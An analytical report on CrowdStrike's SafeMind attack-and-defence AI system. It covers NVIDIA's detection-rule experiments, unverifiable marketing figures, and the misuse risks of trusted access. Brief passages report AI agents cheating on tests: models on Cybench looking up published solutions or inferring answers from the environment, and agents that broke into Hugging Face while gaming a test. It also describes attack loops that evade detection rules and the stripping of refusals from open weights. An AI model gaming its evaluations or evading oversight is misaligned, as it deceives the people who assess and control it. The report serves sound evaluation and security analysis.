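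Checking old defences also takes time. If SafeMind adds one recording per round and replays the whole collection after each new rule, 100 rounds require 5,050 replays. That is manageable because a replay only runs queries over stored records. Live attacks take much longer. Lanier and colleagues' method must estimate the result of every attacker against every defender, so 20 of each makes 400 pairings and 40 of each makes 1,600. Each pairing needs many simulator runs. The method saves time by simulating only the pairings most likely to affect the result and predicting the others.

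CrowdStrike can't rely on replays alone, because a recording preserves the network as it was on the day of the attack. If the company later replaces its remote-help program, a rule tied to the old program will still pass its replay but will miss a real attack through the new one. Nobody is likely to notice, because a rule that has stopped working raises no alerts, and neither does a working rule when there is no attack. Only a fresh attack on an up-to-date copy of the network would expose the problem.

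To choose which old rules to retire, CrowdStrike could switch off a rule, replay all the recorded attacks, and check whether the remaining rules still detect every one. A rule that seems redundant in this test could still be the only one that would catch the next attack, because two rules that catch the same recording may behave differently when an intruder changes tools. Running several new attacks with the rule switched off before deleting it would be safer.

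## The test results and the advertised figures

The public figures on SafeMind's performance come from NVIDIA and CrowdStrike. NVIDIA's technical post describes one small experiment, with counts, conditions and a list of weaknesses, so an outsider can check its reasoning. CrowdStrike advertised a handful of percentages from private tests, which can't be checked in this way.

### Rules against the recorded attack

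NVIDIA began with a backtest, which shows whether a rule detects the recorded attack that prompted it. The baseline was Nemotron 3 Ultra in a default harness, without CrowdStrike's specialised rule writer. Over eight sessions with different random seeds, an average of 16.5% of the rules detected the attack. NVIDIA then added the tuned harness, the customised Nemotron 3 Super, background knowledge, tools and the checks on each draft. Over six sessions, this full pipeline averaged 41.9%, about 2.5 times as high.

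NVIDIA changed the harness and the models together, and it acknowledges that the improvement can't be attributed to either alone. Testing the tuned harness with the ordinary Super, and the default harness with the customised Super, would have helped to separate the two effects.

Other evidence suggests that both the harness and the training mattered. *Beyond the Model*, a CrowdStrike post about using AI to find software flaws, reported that the harness had made more difference than the choice of model. Similarly, on *CTI-REALM*, Microsoft's benchmark for agents that write detection rules, giving GPT-5 Mini prepared notes closed a third of the gap between it and the full GPT-5. Training also helps, as it did with CrowdStrike's earlier query writer.

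The 41.9% is a little puzzling because the harness rejects any rule that matches nothing on replay, so every surviving rule should match something in the recording. The percentage may include the rejected drafts. Some surviving rules may also have matched harmless events, since NVIDIA had a third-party model judge whether each match was the intended attack. The post doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

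NVIDIA also gives only the averages. If one of the six sessions had scored 90%, the other five would have averaged about 32%. A customer who ran SafeMind once would then be more likely to get a result near 32%.

### Rules against eight new attacks

For the live-fire test, NVIDIA deployed the rules that had passed the backtest and launched eight new attacks from the same family of scenarios. It compared the Nemotron pipeline with what it calls "the complete frontier system", without naming the frontier model or describing its harness.

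| | Nemotron pipeline | Frontier system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules deployed | 11 | 35 |
| Rules that detected at least one attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| Average hits per rule | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Detecting rules that stayed quiet on harmless activity | 4 | 9 |
| Attacks covered by those quiet rules | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Rules that passed every check | 3 | 0 |

NVIDIA calls the rules in the last row "gold". To qualify, a rule had to detect a new attack, trigger no alerts on the available harmless activity and pass a review. The reviewer looked for a rule that described the attacker's behaviour, combined several signals and contained no details specific to the environment, such as a machine's name. Together, the three gold rules detected all eight attacks.

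The best-supported result in the table, which covers both systems, is that 31 of the 46 rules detected none of the new attacks, although all 46 had passed a backtest. The new attacks were of a familiar kind, so a bigger change of method would presumably have defeated more rules. A company that accepts AI-written rules because they detect a recorded attack can expect many of them to miss the next intruder.

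If 41.9% of the Nemotron pipeline's rules pass the backtest and 45% of those detect a new attack, about 19% of all the rules it writes do both. This is a rough estimate that assumes the 11 rules are typical of the six sessions. The same calculation isn't possible for the frontier system because NVIDIA doesn't give its backtest rate.

### Which system did better

The Nemotron pipeline had the higher share of working rules, 5 of 11 against 10 of 35, but with only 11 rules the lead could easily be luck. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.46, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Researchers usually want this chance, called the p-value, to be below 0.05. The Nemotron result alone is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 77%.

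If the true rates were 45% and 29%, NVIDIA would have needed about 130 rules from each system for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05.

The result for gold rules is stronger. Three of 11 against none of 35 gives a p-value of about 0.01. But this result depends on very few rules. If the reviewer had rejected one of the three, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

Both calculations are rough because they treat each rule as a separate trial. Rules from one session start from the same reconstruction of the attack, so one good idea or mistake can affect several of them. If all three gold rules came from one session, they might be three versions of the same rule. NVIDIA hasn't published which rules came from which session.

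The gold standard also suits SafeMind's harness, because its linter already rejects rules that name a machine or an address and its judge already looks for several signals. If the frontier system had no such checks, some of its rules may have failed the review over something easy to fix, such as a machine's name in an otherwise good rule. The standard is reasonable, but a fairer comparison would run the frontier model inside CrowdStrike's harness.

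The frontier system did better by some measures, producing more than three times as many rules that passed the backtest as the Nemotron pipeline, though NVIDIA doesn't say how many sessions the frontier system had. If the average hits per rule include rules that never detected anything, multiplying them by the number of rules gives about 39 hits for the frontier system and 29 for the Nemotron pipeline. If the averages cover only rules that detected something, the totals are about 11 and 13.

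A defender probably cares most about how many attacks the quiet rules covered. The Nemotron pipeline covered all eight attacks with four rules, while the frontier system covered seven with nine. Fewer rules are easier to review and maintain, but the test doesn't show that the Nemotron pipeline would stop noticeably more intruders.

### What the experiment left out

NVIDIA acknowledged the limits of its test. The test covered one scenario family, so a system that writes good rules for stolen passwords, for example, might write poor ones for remote-help scams. The simulated network also had little harmless traffic, which made the noise test easy, but one of the five Nemotron pipeline rules that detected attacks still failed it.

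Three of the eight live-fire runs also had harness failures, but NVIDIA kept the runs because their telemetry was complete. An attack that breaks down partway leaves fewer steps for a rule to detect, but both systems faced the same eight attacks, so this probably didn't favour either much. NVIDIA called the exercise a "directional system-level case study, not a general benchmark", which is a fair description.

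NVIDIA doesn't report giving the attacker the new rules before these runs. The test therefore shows how well the rules work against ordinary variation between attacks. An intruder who knows the rules and tries to avoid them would be harder to defend against.

NVIDIA didn't test rules written by human detection engineers, so the results don't show whether SafeMind's rules are better or worse than those a company already has. It also didn't report how long either system took or what it cost, even though low cost is CrowdStrike's most striking claim.

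### The advertised figures

In its launch release, CrowdStrike compared SafeMind with "leading frontier models and open-source baselines". In its technical post and its account of the keynote, NVIDIA repeated other CrowdStrike figures that cover only the Blue Solano model.

| Claim | Subject | Compared with | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% higher detection rate | SafeMind | Leading frontier models and open-source baselines | Launch release |
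| Six times faster end-to-end remediation | SafeMind | Leading frontier models and open-source baselines | Launch release |
| 99% lower cost of detection and remediation | SafeMind | Leading frontier models and open-source baselines | Launch release |
| 13% more accurate | Blue Solano | The leading proprietary frontier model tested | NVIDIA's technical post |
| 97% lower cost | Blue Solano | The leading proprietary frontier model tested | NVIDIA's technical post |
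| 99% lower cost | Blue Solano | Leading frontier models | NVIDIA's keynote account |

None of these sources names a competing model or describes the tasks. On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (2026) pointed out that the release did not name the models or describe the method. eWeek's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind* warned against treating the figures as independent evidence of performance in production.

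The advertised 29% is SafeMind's advantage over its competitors. A different 29% appears in NVIDIA's live-fire test, where it is the share of the competing frontier system's rules that detected a new attack.

"Detection rate" could mean the share of attacks that raise an alert, the share of individual attack steps detected, or the share of rules that work. In NVIDIA's own results, the choice of measure changes which system wins. The Nemotron pipeline beat the frontier system by 59% on the share of rules that detected a new attack, and by 14% on attacks covered with quiet rules. But the frontier system had about a third more total hits, on the more natural reading of NVIDIA's averages. A company that chose its measure after seeing these results could advertise whichever figure suited it best.

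It is also unclear whether the 29% is a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points. If a competitor detected 50% of attacks, SafeMind would detect 64.5% in the first case and 79% in the second. Because no system can detect more than 100% of attacks, the competitor in the test can't have detected more than about 78% if the improvement is relative, or 71% if it is in points.

The same problem affects the claim that Blue Solano is 13% more accurate. If the competitor was right 60% of the time, Blue Solano was right either 68% or 73% of the time, depending on whether the 13% is a relative gain or percentage points. "Accurate" might also refer to writing valid queries, finding the right events or sorting alerts, which are very different skills. CrowdStrike was clearer about its earlier query writer, naming the competing models and publishing two scores for each.

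Frontier models can also score badly if a test counts each refusal to answer as a missed detection. They refused to answer during Hugging Face's investigation, for example. Scoring refusals this way would be fair for a defender who has only the public version, but less fair for one with vetted access to a model that refuses fewer security requests. CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed how often the competing models refused or which kind of access it used.

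The claim of "six times faster end-to-end remediation" depends on when timing starts and stops. It might start when the attack begins or when an alert appears, and stop when the system proposes a fix or when the fix is working. If a person had to approve the frontier model's actions but not SafeMind's, much of the difference could be time spent waiting for approval. NVIDIA's experiment can't support this figure because it ended with detection rules and didn't measure network repair.

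Savings of 97% and 99% imply costs that differ by a factor of three. If a job costs $100 with a frontier model, it would cost $3 after a 97% saving and $1 after a 99% saving. CrowdStrike may have compared the whole system in one case and only the model in the other, but that can't explain why NVIDIA's two posts give different savings for the same model, Blue Solano. The posts may refer to different competitors or tests.

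A large saving is plausible, since Nemotron 3 Super uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time. CrowdStrike hasn't said whether it compared prices or computing costs, or whether it measured them per request or per successful result. A model that is cheap per request can lose much of its advantage if it needs twenty attempts to succeed. Customers benefit from the savings only if CrowdStrike's prices reflect them.

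*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) offers a better way to report cost. It compares models in the same harness on both cost and success, for attack and defence, and looks at where a bigger budget changes the score. With a comparison like that, a customer could see whether Blue Solano's lower cost comes with lower quality.

By late November, the lab's web page was vaguer than the launch release. CrowdStrike used the page to claim better accuracy, speed and cost than "the general-purpose models CrowdStrike has tested", but gave no numbers.

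### CrowdStrike's own standards for a test

In August 2026, just before the launch, CrowdStrike published two criticisms of the way AI companies test security models. The first, *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (6 August), argued that companies concentrate on finding software flaws because the results are easy to score, although 69% of breaches in a large survey began in other ways. CrowdStrike called for tests of the work defenders do, based on real telemetry and adapted to each customer.

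The second, CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026), appeared on 19 August. The title refers to optimising a model for a test instead of for the skill the test is meant to measure. CrowdStrike complained that benchmarks rarely report the harm done by mistakes and that leaderboards give little weight to time and cost. A high average can also hide a dangerous weakness, for example when a system handles 97% of cases but the other 3% are attack paths that an intruder can use together.

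CrowdStrike also objected to publishing only the best runs. It called it "grade inflation, not rigor" to count a task as solved after one success in ten attempts with no limit on spending. It also cited a finding about Cybench, a well-known set of hacking challenges. Dreadnode, a company that tests AI security, found that more than a third of passes on individual Cybench tasks involved cheating. Some models looked up published accounts of the attacks, and others inferred answers from details of the test environment.

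These are good criticisms, and most of them apply to the figures CrowdStrike published thirteen days later. The launch release doesn't mention false positives, results for different kinds of attack, the number of runs or the variation between them. It gives speed and cost only as ratios to unknown amounts. CrowdStrike had written that its methods let it measure "the full error distribution" of a system and report it meaningfully, but the release doesn't include a distribution.

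NVIDIA's technical post meets the August standards much better. It gives counts and averages across sessions, includes tests for noise and discloses failed runs. It also covers detection engineering, one of the neglected skills that CrowdStrike wanted companies to test. Its main failings by the same standards are that it omits costs and that the tests used little harmless traffic.

CrowdStrike has plausible reasons for keeping its tests private. Once test questions are public, models can learn the answers in training, and attackers can see which weaknesses defenders consider important. CrowdStrike says it adds new material, rotates its test sets and separates the people who write the tests from those who build the systems. It also uses copies of real customers' environments, which it could not reasonably publish.

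These reasons justify keeping the questions secret, but not withholding the names of the competing models, the number of tasks, the definition of a detection or the rate of false positives. Publishing those details wouldn't give a model the answers or help an intruder much. CrowdStrike could also let an outside organisation run the secret test and publish the results.

Nobody outside CrowdStrike knows how many private tests it ran, so readers can't tell whether the advertised figures are typical or the most flattering. CrowdStrike warned that published benchmark results tend to come from unusually strong runs, and a company choosing which private results to advertise is also tempted to pick its best.

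### Public tests that SafeMind could take

CrowdStrike helped create the CyberSOCEval benchmark, which it released with Meta in September 2025. In the announcement, CrowdStrike (2025) argued that without clear benchmarks it is hard to know which AI systems give defenders an advantage. It hasn't published a CyberSOCEval score for Blue Solano in its launch release or on the lab's page.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first has 609 questions about malware, based on records of what malicious programs did when researchers ran them in CrowdStrike's Falcon Sandbox. The second has 588 questions about 45 threat reports. Language models wrote most of the questions, and security experts checked them. A question can have several correct answers, and a model must select all of them and nothing else. The models available at the time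 got 15% to 28% of the malware questions and 43% to 53% of the threat-report questions right. Random guessing would have scored under 1% on the malware questions and about 2% on the threat-report questions.

Models that reason at length before they answer gained less here than they do in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues thought training on security data might help, and said they were interested in testing models built for security. Blue Solano is one, so its score would be a useful test of that idea.

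Some evidence already suggests that security training can improve one skill and not another. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) trained a small model on security work for the company Alias Robotics. Its score rose from 7.6% to 21.1% on subtasks from Cybench, but only from 20.3% to 20.7% on the malware questions. An Alias model with 800 billion parameters got 29.7% of those questions right. A good score for Blue Solano at writing rules would likewise be weak evidence that it can analyse malware.

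The same work shows how much a ranking depends on the test conditions. With one attempt, five steps and no extended thinking, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the Cybench subtasks and Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4%. Mayoral-Vilches attributes another model's very low score partly to the software that read its answers. Alias ran the test, and its largest model came first. CrowdStrike's comparison could have similar problems, and outsiders can't rule them out without knowing the test conditions.

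CyberSOCEval has drawbacks as a test of Blue Solano. It tests question answering, while Blue Solano writes rules. Some of the benchmark's threat reports came from CrowdStrike, which trained SafeMind on its own threat intelligence, so they may have been in Blue Solano's training data. Deason and colleagues also warn against using the scores to predict performance at a particular company, although they think the scores can help compare two systems.

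*CTI-REALM* is closer to Blue Solano's job. Microsoft's researchers carried out real attacks on isolated Linux machines and cloud systems and collected telemetry that also included harmless activity. An agent reads threat reports, explores the telemetry and writes a detection rule. The quality of the final rule counts for 65% of the score, and the steps along the way count for 35%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the original test, 0.637 out of 1, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.624. Unlike CrowdStrike, Microsoft's researchers published a 95% confidence interval for each score. The intervals were 0.562 to 0.712 for Opus 4.6 and 0.556 to 0.692 for Opus 4.5, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance. After adding Claude Mythos Preview, Microsoft reported a top score of 0.685.

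Blue Solano would be at a disadvantage on this benchmark because the agents write in Microsoft's query language, and CrowdStrike trained its model for LogScale. CrowdStrike could load the public telemetry into LogScale and score the events that each rule returns. That would change the benchmark, but CrowdStrike could test frontier models on the same version and publish all the results.

ALERT-BENCH is a more direct test than either benchmark of whether a system can leave harmless activity alone. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), it gives an agent alerts from both attacks and normal work, and the agent must search the surrounding telemetry for evidence before dismissing or escalating each one. It would be better suited to testing the whole defensive harness than the rule writer.

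### Independent testing so far

No outside tester appears to have published a result for SafeMind by early December 2026. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026), from January, gave its parent product, Falcon, 100% for both detecting and blocking ransomware attacks, with no false positives. SE Labs ran that test months before SafeMind's launch, so it isn't evidence about SafeMind. Because Falcon already had a perfect score, the test also could not show a 29% improvement. In August, CrowdStrike likewise complained that benchmarks become less useful as the leading systems approach the maximum score.

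In SiliconANGLE's *Frontier AI research moves into cyber defense as attackers gain speed* (2026), Bartley Richardson, the head of CrowdStrike's lab, said that the 29% and the sixfold speed-up came from the company's own evaluations. He also said that accuracy should come before cost and speed. The article reported that the lab would publish benchmarking and validation work.

Dreadnode, a possible outside tester, may soon belong to CrowdStrike. At its European conference in November, CrowdStrike announced that it intended to buy the company, whose finding about cheating it had cited in August. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, reported that CrowdStrike expected its two planned acquisitions to strengthen SafeMind. Dreadnode's staff could make the internal tests harder to cheat, but their results would no longer be independent after a purchase.

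Any new test would also need newer competitors. The frontier models that CrowdStrike beat are at least three months old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every attempt. However, eWeek noted in September that OpenAI had tested Astra mainly on developing exploits, while CrowdStrike's figures were for detection and remediation. A model that is better at breaking into networks may also be better at writing rules to detect intruders, but nobody has published a comparison with Blue Solano that would show this.

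## Who can use SafeMind, and the risk of misuse

So far CrowdStrike sells only one part of SafeMind, a service in which Red Tempest reviews customers' code for vulnerabilities. That was the only commercial offering named on its page about the lab as of 25 November 2026, where CrowdStrike described both models as components of future products. In its launch release, CrowdStrike wrote that the system "will operate natively" in Falcon, and that trusted users would get the standalone models and harnesses through Project QuiltWorks, a coalition of companies it leads. Mboizi noted the next day that CrowdStrike had announced neither prices nor general availability.

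The full loop of attack and defence doesn't appear to have gone on sale by early December. Montenegro wrote in September that SafeMind's capabilities "ship natively inside Falcon", but CrowdStrike's own statement was about the future.

### The code-review service

CrowdStrike launched the service, Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience, in April, before SafeMind, as a twelve-month renewable subscription that used models from OpenAI and Anthropic (CrowdStrike, 2026). The models scan a customer's applications for flaws, and human red-team experts confirm and rank the results. Consultants or the customer's own programmers then repair the code. In November, CrowdStrike wrote on the service's page that it now applies SafeMind "alongside our premier access to frontier models". It doesn't explain how it divides the work among the models, so a customer can't tell how many of the flaws Red Tempest found.

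Suppose a company has written its own billing website. A model reading the code might find that customers can see someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The model reports the flaw, and a programmer adds the missing check. Nobody has attacked a network, so there is no telemetry to search and no detection rule to write.

| | Code review | Attack-and-defence loop |
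|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Custom applications and the outside software they depend on | A simulated copy of a network |
| What it produces | A list of vulnerabilities | Detection rules |
| What happens next | People confirm the flaws and repair the code | The attacking agent tries again |
| Role of Blue Solano | None described | Apparently writes the rules |
| Status in late 2026 | On sale | Tested on NVIDIA's simulated network |

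Code review has a clear advantage because a repair removes the weakness, while a detection rule leaves the route open. But it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or fake help-desk calls. CrowdStrike criticised AI companies in August for concentrating on software flaws, but three months later it offered SafeMind commercially only for finding them.

The advertised detection figures are of little use in judging how well SafeMind does this job. *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind* (Villamil, 2026) quoted a more relevant claim, that SafeMind was "52% better than the best frontier model" at identifying vulnerabilities and other issues, and 98% cheaper. Kurtz didn't name the other model or give the number of false findings. A reviewer that finds 52% more real flaws could still be worse to work with if it also reports three times as many false ones.

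CrowdStrike hasn't published a false-positive rate for Red Tempest, but it has for an earlier system. In July, it reported that frontier models in a generic harness had false-positive rates of nearly 80% when looking for vulnerabilities, and that its own harness cut this to about 20%. If the rate means the share of reported flaws that were wrong, an expert who checked five findings would get about one real flaw with the generic harness and about four with CrowdStrike's, which would save a lot of expensive time.

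CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have named a SafeMind customer or reported any revenue from it. According to 24/7 Wall St., when the company announced its quarterly results on 23 November, Kurtz said that Falcon Guardian, its product for securing AI agents, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The lack of a figure for SafeMind is unsurprising, since SafeMind is three months old and customers buy it as part of another service. CrowdStrike is still investing in SafeMind, and plans two acquisitions that it expects to strengthen it. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives their combined price.

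### Project QuiltWorks

CrowdStrike launched the QuiltWorks coalition on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The coalition aims to find, rank and repair the flaws in companies' software that frontier models were starting to uncover. Its other founding members were Accenture, EY, IBM Cybersecurity Services, Kroll and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models, CrowdStrike uses Falcon's data to judge which flaws an intruder could reach, and the consulting firms help with repairs.

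Project QuiltWorks has grown quickly. In May CrowdStrike (2026) added eight companies, including KPMG, Infosys and Armadin, whose own AI attacker runs continuous attacks across a customer's infrastructure. Insurers and brokers such as Liberty Mutual and Marsh also joined, according to Security MEA's *CrowdStrike Partners with Cyber Insurers to Tackle Frontier AI Risk*. In August CrowdStrike (2026) added seven distributors and service providers to reach small businesses, and in September CrowdStrike (2026) named ten more partners in the United States and Canada. The Swiss firm Kudelski Security joined in November, according to Kudelski Group's *Kudelski Security Joins CrowdStrike Project QuiltWorks* (2026).

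QuiltWorks is an odd place for a restricted model. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, said in August that its sales partners would let it "reach every organization, regardless of size, sector, or geography", whereas trusted access is supposed to keep a model away from most people. CrowdStrike could do both by giving Red Tempest to only a few members, but it hasn't announced how many will get it or how it will choose them. In its September release, nine days after SafeMind's launch, the company listed OpenAI's, Anthropic's and NVIDIA's models as the ones behind QuiltWorks and didn't mention SafeMind.

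### The unpublished rules

CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have published any rules for trusted access to SafeMind. Its announcements about QuiltWorks don't explain how it vets users, what it logs, which networks users may attack or when it would withdraw access. Private contracts may cover all of this, but an outsider can't tell whether "trusted access" means a careful check of each user or a clause in a reseller's agreement.

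The QuiltWorks partner network has more than 10,000 certified professionals. Vetting a consulting firm establishes that it is a real business with a reputation to lose, but reveals little about the employee using SafeMind. If one in a thousand of those professionals were dishonest, that would be ten people. CrowdStrike could reduce that number by vetting individuals and limiting Red Tempest to the few who need it.

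The most important rule for an attacking model is probably which targets it may attack. Inside Falcon, CrowdStrike could confine Red Tempest to the simulated network, or at most to machines with that customer's sensors. A consultant running the standalone harness might have no such limit. The harness would then need proof of permission, such as a signed list of addresses from the network's owner, and would have to reject any other target.

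Logging should be easier, because the range in NVIDIA's test already kept a trace of every action. CrowdStrike could require the same logging from trusted users and store a copy where those users can't alter it. The logs would need protection, since each would describe how to break into a particular company.

The closest published term on withdrawal predates QuiltWorks. A July 2024 version of CrowdStrike's general partner agreement allowed the company to discontinue any product after giving partners written notice. That is an ordinary commercial term, and advance notice would be far too slow if a partner's employee were using Red Tempest against a stranger's network.

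CrowdStrike's ability to withdraw access also depends on where the model runs. If Red Tempest stays on CrowdStrike's servers and users connect to it, the company can cut them off in seconds. If CrowdStrike gives users the weights, it can cancel their contracts but can't delete their copies. "Standalone" could mean either arrangement, and CrowdStrike hasn't specified which.

### How an intruder could use Red Tempest

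A route into a network works for anyone who can follow it, including attackers. In its July post arguing for open models in defence, CrowdStrike acknowledged that adversaries can turn the same capabilities into weapons.

Code review also creates a risk of misuse, because CrowdStrike designed Red Tempest to review "underlying software dependencies" as well as a customer's own code. Thousands of companies may use the same open-source library. If the model finds an unknown flaw in that library for one customer, everyone who reads the report learns a possible way into the others. Those companies stay exposed until the library's maintainers fix the flaw and each company installs the new version. CrowdStrike doesn't explain on the service's page how it reports such flaws to maintainers or who may see them before they are fixed.

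The case for giving defenders these models anyway is that attackers already have them. In an interview that Villamil reported, Kurtz said the industry "got lucky" because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face "were just cheating on a test". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, argued in the QuiltWorks announcement that "stronger capabilities in trusted hands" would help find and fix flaws faster.

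The Hugging Face break-in supports this much better for Blue Solano than for Red Tempest, because the company's investigators needed a model that would read the intruders' commands without refusing, not one that could attack. A better argument for Red Tempest comes from the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, where one model failed and a stronger one succeeded.

CrowdStrike's own warnings are also a good argument for caution. In the August release about small businesses, it warned that as advanced models spread, "nearly any adversary" can discover, chain and exploit vulnerabilities at machine speed. At the company's European conference in November, Kurtz said that agents put advanced attacks within reach of many more people, Alspach reported. If that is right, a leaked Red Tempest would most help attackers who currently lack the skill to do much harm.

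Physically stealing the model might not be difficult. CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed its size, but if it has 120 billion parameters like Nemotron 3 Super, its weights would take up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The stolen weights also wouldn't include the permissions and safety checks, which CrowdStrike places in the harness.

Someone could also misuse the harness without the model, because it can run models from other companies. CrowdStrike's own figures on false positives suggest that a good harness makes a large difference. If OpenAI or Anthropic hosts the model, the provider's limits would still apply. But no provider monitors an open-weight model on the user's own machine, and further training can remove its refusals. CrowdStrike was therefore right to put the harnesses under trusted access along with the models.

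These restrictions can also achieve only so much because CrowdStrike builds SafeMind's models from Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. Keeping Red Tempest private therefore protects only what CrowdStrike added. An attacker could already start building a similar model from Nemotron, though the result would probably be worse without CrowdStrike's data.

The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download by the middle of 2027. Restrictions on Red Tempest would then have provided a delay of months rather than years, which would still help a company with many flaws to repair.

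The danger Red Tempest would add depends on its strength, which CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed. If it is weaker than the best free models, a thief would gain little from it, but a customer who relies on it would also get a weak test. The better it does its advertised job, the more the unpublished rules matter.

### Whether the defensive model makes the attacking one safer

CrowdStrike presents the pairing as a safety feature, and its launch release described SafeMind as "one system designed to deliver AI safety". Mboizi contrasted SafeMind, which puts attack and defence in "a controlled, continuous loop", with Anthropic's practice of blocking potentially harmful uses of its Mythos model by default.

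Running Red Tempest in a loop with Blue Solano, the defensive model, doesn't control who can use Red Tempest. Neither company has published anything suggesting that Red Tempest needs Blue Solano to run, and CrowdStrike already uses Red Tempest for code review with no described role for Blue Solano. An intruder with a copy of Red Tempest could run it without the defensive model.

The pairing reduces the risk for a customer who runs the loop. The rules it produces should detect some attacks regardless of who launches them, and should work best against a stolen Red Tempest, because Blue Solano would have written them in response to that model's attacks. But a hospital that doesn't use Falcon would face the same stolen model without those rules. CrowdStrike could share the most general rules with all its customers or publish them, but it hasn't announced plans to do either.

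A malicious user could do more harm with the full loop than with the attacking model alone. In NVIDIA's design, the attacking harness is shown each new detection rule and looks for a way around it. This helps find gaps in a defence, but it can also produce attacks that Falcon won't notice, and a malicious user could stop the loop as soon as one got through. CrowdStrike should therefore guard the records of undetected attacks at least as closely as the model's weights.

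Whether the benefit of pairing the two AIs outweighs the added danger depends on how widely defenders use the rules before someone misuses the attack AI. For now the danger outweighs the benefit, because the benefit comes from the part of SafeMind that customers can't yet buy.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict similar models

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos to the organisations in Project Glasswing. By August, according to Mboizi, it had opened Mythos to businesses in a public beta. Potentially harmful capabilities are off by default, but researchers and organisations doing "legitimate work" can apply to have them switched on. CrowdStrike (2026) said in April that it was a verified participant in Anthropic's cyber verification scheme.

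OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also bases access on who the user is, giving vetted defenders stronger capabilities for security work. CrowdStrike belongs to this programme too, so it is a vetted user of two other companies' models while it sets up vetting for its own. It should know from experience which checks are useful and which only slow people down.

Anthropic offers a useful middle level of access that CrowdStrike hasn't described for SafeMind. A business can use Mythos for ordinary work without gaining its most dangerous abilities, so a stolen password for that account would do less damage. Both AI companies also run their models on computers they control, which lets them watch for abuse and stop it.

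Default refusals would suit Red Tempest less well, because a red-team model that refused to attack would be useless. Whether the request "find a way into this database" is legitimate or criminal depends on who owns the database, which the request alone doesn't show, so proof of permission matters more for Red Tempest than for a general-purpose model. CrowdStrike could still copy the middle level by offering code review widely and live attacks only to a few, and its first product may be a step in that direction. Montenegro reported that the company was holding the models back from broad release "on guardrail grounds".

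### What CrowdStrike and its partners stand to gain

CrowdStrike's partners welcomed SafeMind because they hope it will reduce analysts' workload. Bill Fryberger of EY told CRN that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber had "just put more pressure on a defender", because a tired analyst has to investigate and fix each new finding. He thought SafeMind could also help with the fixing. Jordan Hildebrand of World Wide Technology, a reseller, expected it to take over much of the work of building and checking detection rules.

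The complaint about other models is believable. In May, CrowdStrike reported that one large EY client had identified nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours of using QuiltWorks. An analyst who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 375 years to review them all. CrowdStrike presented this as an early success, though it conceded that "not everything can be patched".

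But the relief that Fryberger and Hildebrand described would come from the loop. The service on sale finds more flaws, and that kind of help created the backlog. Its human experts rank the findings and discard false ones, so a customer should get a shorter and better list than a model alone would produce, though someone still has to repair the code.

Often that will be a partner who charges a fee. EY is a founding member of QuiltWorks and sells this kind of work. Joseph Lentine of SHI, another reseller, told CRN that his company was interested because there would be "some sort of services drag", the trade's term for the extra consulting that comes with a product. Partners would have less to sell if SafeMind removed most of the work, so their enthusiasm suggests they expect plenty to remain.

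Channel Dive pointed out that partners that build their services around one vendor's platform may also find it hard to stand out. CrowdStrike has since turned the QuiltWorks method into a product, Falcon IQ, which Smith (2026) described in *CrowdStrike Expands Project QuiltWorks With Falcon IQ* as giving partners a more structured approach. Customers may reasonably wonder what one partner offers that another with the same software doesn't.

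Kurtz spoke openly about CrowdStrike's commercial interest. He told CRN that he would be happy for customers to use SafeMind, another company's model or a mixture, and called this "a much broader monetization opportunity". He added, "When you're in the token flow, that's a different trajectory". AI companies usually charge for each token their models read or write, so a security company that has mostly sold subscriptions could take a share of that spending every time an agent runs. Kurtz also said that partners wanted direct access to the models, and could do "a lot more things" with them that way than through Falcon. Direct access therefore gives CrowdStrike another source of revenue, but it is also the hardest form of access to supervise.

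Charging by the token would give CrowdStrike a reason to keep the loop running, since each round uses tokens whether it finds a new route or only has the attacker wait one minute longer to evade a time limit. Under a fixed price, CrowdStrike would pay for every extra round and might stop too soon. A customer could avoid both problems by agreeing on a stopping rule in advance.

The low costs that CrowdStrike advertises appeal to partners. Several partners said in *Open Models, Harnesses Key To Making AI-Powered Security ‘Sustainable’* (Alspach, 2026) that open models and specialised harnesses would be increasingly important to keeping AI security tools affordable. The suppliers of premium models are also becoming competitors to CrowdStrike. In April, Anthropic launched Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and writes patches for them. CrowdStrike offers a similar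 service that uses Anthropic's models.

The insurers in the QuiltWorks coalition have a different interest from the other members because they lose money when a customer is breached. Security MEA reported that the members plan to combine claims data with CrowdStrike's findings. If the insurers compared claims from similar companies with and without SafeMind, they could learn whether it prevents expensive breaches, which no test on a simulated network can establish. The full product would have to be on sale first, and they would then probably need a year or more of claims.
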